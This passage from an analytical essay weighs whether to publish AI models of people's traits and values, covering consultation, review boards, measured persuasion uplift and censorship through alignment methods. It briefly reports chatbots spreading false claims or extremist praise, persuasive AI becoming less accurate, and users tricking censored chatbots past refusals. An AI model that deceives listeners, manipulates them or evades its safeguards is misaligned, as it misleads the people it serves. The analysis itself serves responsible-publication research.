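| Share of the error variance common to all five | At least one publishes | The five publish on their average |
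|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1% |
| Half | 41% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, because the most optimistic of five like-minded people is not much more optimistic than the others, but they also make consultation less useful. If half the variance in people's errors is shared, acting on the group's average judgment still leaves a 10% chance of a harmful publication. If all of it is shared, five people judge no better than one. An author who asks four colleagues from the same laboratory may therefore learn much less than from four independent advisers.

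Requiring everyone to agree would block too many worthwhile publications. If the true value of publication is +1, each of the five approves it 84% of the time, but all five approve it only 42% of the time. A majority would approve it 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who would have been released from the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Conjecture's rule that every member of a secret project must agree before the project becomes more open has the same weakness.

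### Whom to ask and what to show them

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work: what the paper contributes and why, what might follow from it, and how much computing it used, which indicates what a misuser would have to spend to train a similar model. They should also make the consequences of their work a normal topic of conversation. Heads of laboratories should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend people who point out harmful ones. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have engaged with the consequences, and should set up a separate review of the risk itself.

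Early consultation helps because a team can change a plan more easily than a finished paper. After the bird flu papers, many people wanted to know why nobody had flagged the research earlier, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. For a value model, the best time to first consult others is before anyone collects data, when the team can still decide to do without names or sensitive traits.

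The stages below adapt Partnership on AI's advice to a value model. The limits on what each adviser sees are an addition to it.

| Stage | Whom to ask | What they see | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collecting data | Colleagues, and someone from another discipline | The aim and the plan | Could a less risky design answer the same question? |
| Once the model works | A safety researcher and people who study manipulation or fraud | Its accuracy, and the data and computing it needs | What could someone do with this that they can't do now? |
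| While drafting the paper | People like those the model describes | A plain account of what it infers and who would have it | Which uses would harm you or make you withdraw your data? |
| Before release | One or two earlier advisers whose doubts remain | The full paper, and supervised access to the model | Which parts should we release, and to whom? |

A safety researcher can judge whether a method would make AI systems more capable but may know little about telephone fraud. A fraud investigator will probably know which predictions a criminal would pay for. Neither can say how the people in the dataset would feel about publication. Ruth, the traveller whose priorities a resort could exploit, might not care who knows that she likes cheap holidays but might object strongly to a company knowing that guilt about her children makes her spend more. Partnership on AI recommends consulting vulnerable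 or affected communities. It also suggests an exercise in which some participants imagine everything the research could lead to and others propose remedies.

Authors should ask advisers about the particular piece of work. An adviser asked whether a model of people's values is dangerous can truthfully say that such models can be used for manipulation, but that doesn't help the author decide. Partnership on AI tells authors to focus on the extra capability their own work adds and to cite earlier papers for the general risks. Advisers can do the same. Each should write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, because a confident first speaker can lead the others to repeat a mistake.

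Advisers may still disagree after seeing all the evidence, so the author should settle in advance how to decide. Otherwise, the author may be tempted to keep asking until someone says yes. One wild estimate can't swing a majority vote, but a vote doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If four advisers put the value of publication at +1 and the fifth puts it at −10, a majority favours publishing even though the average is −1.2. Before overruling the fifth adviser, the author should find out what she knows. If she is a fraud investigator who has seen a similar scheme work, her estimate deserves more weight than the others'.

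Some disagreements are about facts that the author can check, such as whether the model predicts people's choices better than a product already on sale. Others are about how much weight to give different harms, which more evidence won't settle. In those cases, the author can publish the parts nobody objects to and hold back the rest, which can still be released later.

The result of a poll on publication also depends on who is polled. Bostrom and colleagues point out that polling only people who are able to take an action leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Researchers who build personal value models have presumably decided that building them is worthwhile, so a poll of them would lean towards release.

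### Advisory and binding review

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 million people. In 2005, researchers finished sequencing the virus's genes, rebuilt it, and submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, *Science* consulted the heads of three US government health and biotechnology offices, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, Health Secretary Michael Leavitt insisted that the NSABB, the board that later reviewed the bird flu papers, examine the work before publication.

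The board, which included specialists in national security and law enforcement as well as biologists, unanimously endorsed publication. Two of the officials whom *Science* had consulted explained the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005), saying that the techniques were already accessible to anyone with the will and means to use them. The results were also immediately useful because they showed that the bird flu then circulating in Asia had acquired five of the ten genetic changes associated with the 1918 virus's spread between people.

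Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his reason was a government directive that research should be published unless it is classified. The board approved the paper, so nobody knows whether he would still have published it if board members had described a specific danger. In the bird flu case, the journals initially followed the board's advice even though it wasn't binding, so advisory review can influence editors if they are willing to listen.

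In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) regard Kennedy's remark as evidence that voluntary restraint isn't enough. Scientists and editors often lack the expertise or the classified information to judge a security risk, and publication helps scientists' careers and publishers' profits. In extreme cases, such as the discovery of an easy way to make a disease as contagious and deadly as smallpox, they think a government could justifiably restrict the information to people who need it to develop protection.

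But Evans and colleagues also warn that repressive governments routinely call speech dangerous in order to censor it. They therefore want oversight of the regulators, in addition to the regulators' own weighing of harms and benefits. This worry is greater for value models than for viruses, because a government that profiles its citizens would be likely to misuse the research and would have a motive to suppress a paper explaining how the profiling works. Few value models could cause harm comparable to smallpox, which also makes state censorship harder to justify. Binding review by a university, a funder or whoever holds the data seems easier to justify, since researchers can agree to the terms beforehand and look for other funding if the terms are unreasonable.

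Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics statements do little to limit military uses of AI when nobody has the authority to stop them. They propose committees at research institutions that could block the transfer or deployment of research when it meets a predefined trigger, such as credible military integration or surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. Representatives of surveilled communities would have the same voting power as technical experts. Researchers could appeal, and institutions would have to protect those who refuse military work from retaliation. Universities could write these rules into their contracts, and funders could write them into their grants, without a new treaty.

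The veto would apply to transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication". This protects academic freedom, but for a value model with open weights, a veto has to come before publication to have any effect. Sahoo and colleagues mention delaying publication until someone has assessed the risk, which would partly solve this problem.

Sahoo and colleagues offer only weak evidence that a veto works. In their toy model, responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more people share it. With the default of six people, about 13% of responsibility is enforceable without a veto. With a veto, all of it is, but only because the model defines it that way. They acknowledge that researchers still need to study real veto decisions.

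### Conferences and ethics boards

Conferences already have a limited veto, because they can reject papers. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of broader impacts. Partnership on AI reports that the term confused people, with some authors taking it to mean benefits and others only risks. For 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that refers explicitly to negative societal impacts, and USENIX Security's 2026 rules on mitigation go further. For a value model, a good question about safeguards would be who can obtain the data and weights, and what prevents them from using the model on people who never agreed to it.

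Partnership on AI wants peer reviewers to assess only how well authors have thought about the risks. A separate panel from several disciplines would decide whether the risks are too great, and whether redaction or restricted access would reduce them enough. If reviewers rejected papers for the dangers that authors disclosed, authors would disclose fewer. If a description of misuse might serve as instructions, authors could show it to reviewers and leave it out of the published version.

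Conference review often comes too late, since many AI researchers release preprints and code without waiting for it. A paper can also be publicized before it is rejected. In 2020, a university press release announced that Springer would publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The following month, a large group of researchers objected in an open letter. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration and had been rejected.

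University ethics boards review projects earlier, but they generally consider only harm to participants. A board might approve a study of Ruth's holiday choices because she consented and the researchers removed her name, without considering how a resort could use the resulting model on a million other travellers. In the United States, much privately funded AI research doesn't need ethics approval, and exemptions for second-hand data may cover much of the rest. Ethics approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone has considered misuse.

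### Leaks, isolation and dissent

Consultation can spread the information it is meant to protect. Suppose an author and four advisers act on their average estimate of the value of a publication whose true value is −1, and each adviser has a 2% chance of leaking the work. The chance that it gets out, through publication or a leak, is about 9%, below the 16% for an author deciding alone. If each adviser has a 4% chance of leaking it, the total rises to 16%, so consulting them does not reduce the risk.

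Advisers who know too little can't judge the risk. The 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, discusses experts who know how to make HIV spread through the air. Outsiders can't assess the danger of releasing that knowledge until they have it, and giving it to them would already be releasing it. The experts can only imagine how outsiders would vote if they were well informed. The problem is usually less severe for value models, because an adviser can assess the danger of a persuasion model from its accuracy and cost without seeing its weights or the messages that worked best.

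An independent researcher may have nobody to ask. In 2021, Partnership on AI suggested a database of experts willing to advise on the consequences of research, but noted that reviewers are generally unpaid and that some of the people most worth asking might have no employer to support their reviewing. A researcher without contacts could write to people who have published related papers or to a journal editor, sending only a summary at first.

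If nobody answers, the researcher can still allow for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case in which true values and errors are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could publish, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold is 1. When publication is worth −1, the threshold of 1 reduces the chance that one of the four publishes from 50% to 9%. When it is worth +1, somebody still publishes 94% of the time. Researchers can't measure value this precisely and may not know how many others have the same result, but they can at least be more cautious when there are probably several.

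The most general objection is that people who ignored their peers have often been right. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissent may be easier to remember than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have helped when scholars were too deferential, because it made them more likely to act, but that modern science has less need of this effect because it rewards originality.

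They also note that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. The same could be true of an employee who discovers that her company uses a value model to target gamblers who are trying to quit. Her colleagues would probably vote against telling the public, but she might win if the gamblers could vote too.

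## How much a published value model adds to misuse

Most arguments about releasing value models turn on how much a release would help a misuser, and few of the people who make them have measured it. The term for this is counterfactual uplift, meaning what a publication adds to a misuser's ability beyond what was already available:

U = H₁ − H₀

H₁ is the harm a misuser can do with the publication, and H₀ is the harm the same misuser could do with the best substitute.

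The effect of Ruth's value model should be measured against H₀, what a marketer could achieve without it. The resort's advertisement about childhood passing quickly was 26 points more likely to sell her a holiday than a plain description. Any travel marketer would have thought of mentioning a discount, which gained 11 points by itself, so the model adds 15. If the marketer could get the childhood advertisement by pasting Ruth's public posts into a commercial chatbot, the model adds nothing.

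H₀ also varies between misusers. It is high for an advertising platform that already records how millions of people respond to its messages, and probably lower for an insurer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cambridge Analytica Scandal Casts Spotlight on Psychographics* reports that health insurers asked Lyle Ungar, a computational modeller at the University of Pennsylvania, to help them learn about prospective customers from social media, and that he refused. The insurers presumably couldn't already do this well, or they wouldn't have asked.

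Evidence about uplift comes from three kinds of test, which people often confuse. The first measures whether a model can infer what a person is like, the second whether it can predict what the person will choose, and the third whether acting on its output changes what the person does. For example, a model could correctly infer that a resort's customer is a devoted parent and predict that she will book a cottage, without helping the resort persuade her to book something else.

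### From Likes to Chiron

In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and the computer scientist Thore Graepel used Facebook Likes from 58,000 volunteers to build a statistical model of personal attributes, including ethnicity, sexual orientation and political views. The study tested only how well the model could infer these attributes. Aleksandr Kogan, who gathered Cambridge Analytica's data and had an obvious reason to play down its accuracy, later told CNN that personality data of this kind was "just not that accurate at the individual level", though quite good for describing New Yorkers as a group.

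Centaur, a language model from 2025, predicts people's choices rather than their traits. Its developers trained it on people's trial-by-trial decisions in cognitive psychology experiments. Ye and colleagues object that such predictors are not grounded in recognised psychological traits and may learn shortcuts that fail on new tasks. Their own model, Chiron, predicts both traits and choices.

Chiron starts from Qwen3.6, an existing language model, and reads whatever records exist of a person, such as questionnaire answers, essays or posts. It condenses them into a list of numbers and subtracts the average list, leaving a description of how this person differs from other people. For each of 109 traits and values, Chiron has learned a direction in the same space. If θ is the angle between the person's difference and that direction, the trait score is

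score = a cos θ + b

where a and b are constants fitted for each trait. The same model then answers multiple-choice questions about the person, and the developers check its answers against ones they held back.

The training and test data contain 288,307 records of people, 1.4 million decisions and about 100,000 trait scores. Of the 53,073 training records for measuring traits, 26,150 are computer-generated questionnaires and stories, and only 3,499 pair a real person's writing with that person's own scores. Just 56 came from myPersonality. Ye and colleagues trained the model on four Nvidia A100 processors, which a modest company could afford. The release therefore mainly saves work, since anyone willing to do it could build something similar.

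| Test | Chiron | Best of three frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with self-reported traits, average of five datasets | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Accuracy in predicting individuals, all 29 domains | 50.4% | 41.8% |
| The 25 domains included in prediction training | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| The four domains left out of prediction training | 39.1% | 37.0% |
| Answers to the World Values Survey | 71.3% | 69.8% |
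| Mental-health condition, from tweets | 46.3% | 23.2% |
| Low self-esteem, from Reddit posts | 88.3% | 48.4% |

The frontier models were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their correlations ranged from 0.320 to 0.353 and their overall accuracy from 39.3% to 41.8%. Ye and colleagues reported all of these figures themselves. They switched off the other models' step-by-step reasoning for the prediction test, which someone misusing a model would have no reason to do.

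The rows with small differences are the most informative about uplift. A misuser will usually want to ask something that Chiron's developers didn't train it on, and there its lead shrinks to about two points. Even that may overstate its advantage, because three of the four omitted domains still supplied data for its trait training. On the fourth, a personality questionnaire called SAPA-2022, Chiron scored 34.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

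Chiron's largest leads are in guessing mental health and self-esteem, which an insurer or a fraudster might want to know. Part of the lead probably comes from learning how each dataset's makers assigned their labels, since Chiron trained on thousands of posts labelled in the same way. Someone trying to find out whether a stranger is actually depressed therefore gains less from Chiron than the table suggests. On Romanian texts whose writers had completed a depression questionnaire, GPT-6 Sol's estimates correlated better with the questionnaire scores than Chiron's did (0.44 against 0.36).

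Ye and colleagues link to the code, weights and data, but prohibit using Chiron for unauthorised profiling, covert surveillance, or high-stakes automated decisions in hiring, credit, insurance or clinical diagnosis. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore this prohibition. The commercial substitutes are only slightly harder to misuse. GPT-6 Sol refused 60 requests in a prediction test of 4,767 cases, and 127 in the test of traits.

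### One person and a million people

A correlation of 0.39 means Chiron's scores account for about 15% of the variation in what people report about themselves (0.39² = 0.152). The table shows how well scores with that correlation identify people's traits, assuming scores and traits both follow a normal distribution. The middle column gives the chance of placing one person in the correct half of the population. The last column covers the case where someone picks the 100,000 highest scorers out of a million people to find the 100,000 who are highest on the trait.

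| Method | One person in the correct half | Correct picks out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 10,000 |
| Best frontier model (0.353) | 61.5% | 24,200 |
| Chiron (0.390) | 62.8% | 26,100 |

Kogan was right about individuals, since a secret policeman who relied on Chiron to decide whether one suspect was unusually anxious would be wrong more than a third of the time. A fraudster with a million addresses can tolerate that error rate, because with Chiron he would reach 26,100 of the people he wants instead of 10,000. But he could already reach 24,200 with a commercial model, so Chiron adds about 1,900 people. It adds many more for a fraudster who has no comparable model to run on his own computer and can't use a commercial one, perhaps because the provider has closed his account.

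Chiron can also simulate groups. Given the text of an experiment, it produces answers for as many simulated participants as the real study had. In 15 studies kept out of training, it correctly predicted the direction of 38 out of 42 effects, compared with 33 to 35 for the frontier models. It was also far better at estimating the size of the effects, which researchers often express as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Chiron's average error was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the frontier models, which simulated people who were too much alike and so exaggerated the differences between groups.

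Someone choosing between two messages mostly needs to know which will work better, and the gain in predicting the direction of effects was three to five out of 42. The experiments used written scenarios from management and psychology research, and nobody knows how well Chiron would do with advertisements or scams.

Some misuses need only predictions about groups. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes a hypothetical simulation of how immigrants behave, which one government might use to design better housing and health services and another to find the enforcement strategy that excludes the most people. The paper points out that nobody can check a prediction about a policy that no government ever tries. This makes the simulation less useful to a careful misuser, but officials can still cite an inaccurate one as neutral evidence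 for treating a group badly. The model's usefulness for that purpose comes from its reputation and hardly depends on its accuracy.

### What a profile adds to a persuasive message

In 2017, Sandra Matz, working with Kosinski, Stillwell and Gideon Nave, directly tested whether knowing people's personalities helps advertisers influence them. They used Facebook Likes to estimate how extraverted and open to experience people were, then showed them advertisements as they browsed. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people were more likely to buy something after seeing an advertisement that matched their personality. Matz and her colleagues warned that an online casino could use the same technique on people with traits linked to pathological gambling.

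Purchases are better evidence than opinions. But an advertisement that suits someone's personality may work better than one that doesn't, and still work no better than the best single advertisement for everybody. A live platform's software also helps decide who in an audience sees each advertisement, so the people who saw a matching one may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The comparison with the best single message sets a limit on what a profile can add. Let f(m, x) be the chance that message m persuades person x. A sender with no profiles can only choose the message that does best on average, while a sender who knew everybody perfectly could choose the best message for each person. The difference is

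G = meanₓ[maxₘ f(m, x)] − maxₘ[meanₓ f(m, x)]

Suppose a message about safety persuades 10% of the more anxious half of a million people and 6% of the calmer half, and a message about saving money does the reverse. Sending either message to everybody persuades 80,000 people. Perfect matching persuades 100,000, so the gain G is 20,000 people, or two percentage points. A sender who matches messages using scores from the best frontier model persuades about 84,600. Using Chiron's scores persuades about 85,100, so the published model adds about 500 people to what a sender could already achieve with a commercial chatbot. The response rates are invented, but the example shows how errors in the profile reduce an already small gain.

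The best measurement comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with an AI that tried to change their minds about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the listener.

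The researchers tested three kinds of personalisation. One put the listener's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the AI's instructions. Another trained the AI on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. The third used all this information to train a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply for that listener. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point in any study. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

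| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| General reward model choosing replies, for frontier models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing in the AI's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| General reward model choosing replies, for open models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |

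The Zurich researchers' draft pointed the same way, since tailoring the comments made almost no difference there either.

These results don't show that personal models are harmless. The profiles were thin (an opinion, a paragraph and nine facts), and none of the experiments gave the AI a record of how the same person had responded to earlier messages, from which it could probably learn much more. Results about political opinions may also be a poor guide to fraud, where knowing that someone's husband has just died could matter more than any argument.

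### Persuasion without a profile

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI, which was instructed to provide information, shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The study didn't test whether a profile of the listener would have helped.

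The study suggests why profiles add so little. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders often said they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

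The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with one or the other. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI used the same strategy with everyone, explaining concretely what a donation achieves.

It is uncertain whether this would work outside a paid study. The participants had agreed to take part, and the opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is a long time to keep the attention of a stranger who can close the window. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. In the fundraising study, its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

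The general reward model in the 2025 study is more worrying for anyone deciding what to publish. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a listener's opinion. At each turn, an AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the researchers used the reward model to select one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

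That reward model is a value model, but it needs no profile of anyone, so privacy rules wouldn't cover it. How much it helps a misuser depends heavily on what they already have. It added 2.32 points to open models but only 0.63 to frontier models. A government with access to a frontier model would gain little from its release, while a fraudster running an open model on a laptop would gain a good deal. The researchers made their code and replication materials public, but they had no weights to release because they had trained the reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

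The extra persuasion also made the open models about two percentage points less accurate. Listeners can't be relied on to notice, because in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether the listener felt lied to.

### Alignment methods in the hands of a censor

A government that can decide what an AI tells people doesn't have to persuade them. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that censors already use the methods for aligning AI with human values. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

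| Method | What a censor needs | How deep the change goes | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the original training and a great deal of computing | Fundamental, because the model never learns what is missing | Chinese companies remove texts containing forbidden keywords |
| Training on preferences or written rules | The weights and moderate to high computing | Persistent, though further training can undo it | Chinese developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts their models must refuse, about half of them on ideology and criticism of the Party |
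| Hidden instructions and output filters | Access to the running system and often little computing | Superficial | A Chinese chatbot, Yi-large, replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Private owners can do the same. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot. The changes apparently came through its hidden instructions, and Grok began promoting claims about a white genocide in South Africa. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", it also praised Hitler. Filtering can also affect models built outside the country that does it. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship has shaped so much of the Chinese text they were trained on.

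This is good evidence that censors use alignment methods, but weaker evidence that publishing research on human values helps them. A censor already knows what it wants to suppress and can write a list of keywords without a theory of motivation. Musk's company needed only a few sentences of instructions. A government can also ban foreign models outright, as China has done, which Ball and Hackemann acknowledge as an objection to their argument.

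Research probably adds more to misuse by closing the gaps in a censor's control. People can sometimes trick a censored chatbot into answering, and some defenders of these tricks see them as a safeguard for freedom of information, like software that gets around internet censorship. Methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, however cleverly someone asks, would probably also work to stop it from discussing Tiananmen Square. A model of citizens' values would help with a different task, such as finding the version of events that citizens are most likely to believe.

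Ball and Hackemann don't call for a halt to alignment research. They point to reported suicides after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and to the help that models without safeguards could give criminals. They expect the need for alignment to grow as AI systems act more independently. They want researchers to take deliberate misuse seriously, auditors to examine how companies align their models, and users to have a real choice between models.

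### Which outputs add most

On this evidence, a theory of motivation adds least to misuse. Byrnes may be right that a manipulator doesn't need to share human instincts, and nothing in the persuasion experiments suggests that a better theory of those instincts would have made the AI more convincing. A general model for inferring traits adds somewhat more, but commercial chatbots can already do most of what it does. It adds more for people whom commercial providers have shut out, and for narrow tasks that its developers specially trained it to do, such as labelling mental-health conditions.

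Records of which messages changed people's minds, and models trained on those records, add the most to misuse. They are directly relevant to influencing people and expensive to reproduce. Records that follow the same individuals over time may well be the worst, but this is a guess.

An experiment could settle much of this. Volunteers would donate some of their writing and agree that an AI might try to persuade them to do something harmless, such as give part of a bonus to charity. Each group of volunteers would talk to the same AI, using the same well-tested strategy, and the researchers would vary only the help the AI received.

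| Group | Extra help for the AI | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | A profile that a commercial chatbot wrote from the volunteer's writing | B − A: what profiling already adds |
| C | A profile from the published value model, using the same writing | C − B: the published model's uplift |
| D | A published reward model that chooses replies, with no profile | D − A: the uplift from general knowledge of what works |
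| E | The volunteer's responses to earlier messages | E − B: the uplift from personal response records |

Researchers should compare group C with group B, not group A, because a misuser without the published model would still have the chatbot. If the outcome is a score from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 between people, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points requires about 34,000 people per group. Detecting a difference of 2.3 points requires about 1,200 per group, so researchers with a modest budget could start with groups A and D. Researchers should run the experiment with both a frontier model and a small open one, because a fraudster with a laptop and a government with a data centre start from different values of H₀.

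## Whether publication helps protection more than misuse, and how long secrecy lasts

A paper that helps a fraudster may help a bank's fraud department more, so its help to misusers is only part of its effect. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe what determines whether a publication helps misuse or protection more. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a paper that helps misuse more could still be worth publishing for its ordinary scientific benefits.

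Some AI researchers have borrowed arguments for publication from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, thought models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous, so he criticised OpenAI for delaying its release. When he later defended the immediate release of his own team's model, he said that such models did carry dangers, and that researchers therefore needed access to guard against misuse. This argument works well for a flaw in a web browser, but it may not work for a model of people.

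### From software flaws to value models

Publication adds little to misuse if misusers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. This is often true of software flaws, because they are in constant supply and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publication would also add little for an advertising platform, which could build its own value model. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable misusers, because many others have less talent and computing power. And some people who could rebuild a model from a paper would never have had the idea themselves.

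Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision about publishing they would want the whole field to make. They think researchers should disregard the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise, ten groups could each publish because they expect the others to, even though all ten would prefer that nobody did.

Misusers must also be able to use what they read. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An idea mostly helps highly capable people who nearly had it themselves, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and model weights help people who couldn't afford the training. Almost anyone can exploit some software flaws with working attack code. Few fraudsters could apply a theory of motivation, but many could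 run a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply.

Knowledge meant for protection can also help attackers. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A program that recognises manipulative messages would have a similar weakness, because a manipulator could run drafts through it and send the ones it missed.

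Publication helps protectors only if it tells them something new and they act on it. A software maker usually wants to fix a flaw and employs people who can. With a value model, a large platform is often the protector best able to act. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that companies like Facebook probably have the insight already because of their expertise, and such a company may also be selling the advertisements. Publication would do more for consumer agencies, banks and independent researchers, who have less data.

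Publication also helps protection only if a fix exists and can spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many users receive the patch automatically. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the master key problem than the software flaw, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no patch can remove and few people would want to give up.

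The right-hand column below applies these questions to value models, which Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss.

| Question | Software flaw | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| Would misusers get it anyway? | Often | Large platforms probably, lone fraudsters probably not |
| Can they use it? | Almost anyone can, given attack code | Hardly anyone with a theory, many people with weights |
| Who would work on protection? | The program's maker | Agencies, banks, researchers, and platforms with mixed motives |
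| Does a protection exist? | Usually a complete one | Only partial ones |
| Can it spread? | Often by automatic update | Quickly on one platform, slowly through law or public awareness |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens misuse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They give reasons and examples but do not count cases.

### Protecting people from value models

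Automatic detection would be the nearest equivalent to a software patch, but it has practical problems. Suppose 1% of a million messages are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 58,500 messages, of which only 9,000 (about 15%) would be manipulative. Detection might also require monitoring private conversations. Manipulators can also adapt. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector had many of them to train on. An advertisement telling a parent that childhood passes quickly would be even harder to flag, because nothing in it is false.

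A published study can give legislators the evidence they need to pass a law forbidding advertisers from targeting people by their anxieties or health. But a fraudster may ignore the law, and a government that profiles its citizens is unlikely to outlaw its own profiling. Platform rules can take effect faster than laws because the company makes one change for everybody, as Facebook did with Likes.

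Public awareness is probably the weakest protection. Some researchers proposed warning society about AI-written text, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is tiring and may lead people to distrust true information as well. Warnings also help less if people can't recognise what they were warned about, and listeners in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing false claims.

Most of these protections depend on a finding rather than a working model. A legislator needs to know that a company can infer anxiety from posts, and how accurately, but has no use for the weights. People who build detectors do need examples and sometimes weights, but they are few enough that researchers can share this material with them privately. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers could put extra effort into defensive tools and publish them more freely than their other work.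 Publishing findings about value models therefore probably helps protection more than misuse, while releasing weights or individual records probably does the opposite.

### Why researchers disagree

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that most disagreements about restricting publication come from specific beliefs that people can discuss separately. Some researchers, though, value openness so highly that they would oppose any restriction on principle.

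People disagree about which harm is worse. One researcher may worry most about criminals, and another about secrecy that leaves a few rich companies and countries in control of AI. More evidence about how much publication helps criminals could change the first researcher's mind but would hardly affect the second. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures would reassure the second somewhat, because a laboratory could no longer use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

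People also disagree about whether restriction works. A researcher may think a persuasion model is dangerous and still publish it, expecting another group to release a similar one within weeks. Someone who expects withholding the model to give defenders enough time to prepare would hold it back. Researchers can study this disagreement because it is about timing.

People also disagree about whether to set norms before the field needs them. In 2019, the answer depended largely on whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon, as they did in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two models made some of the largest jumps in capability the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. There is no comparable jump on record for value models. The argument for acting early is that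 nobody can set up a trusted review process in the week before a release.

### The crowd of about ten

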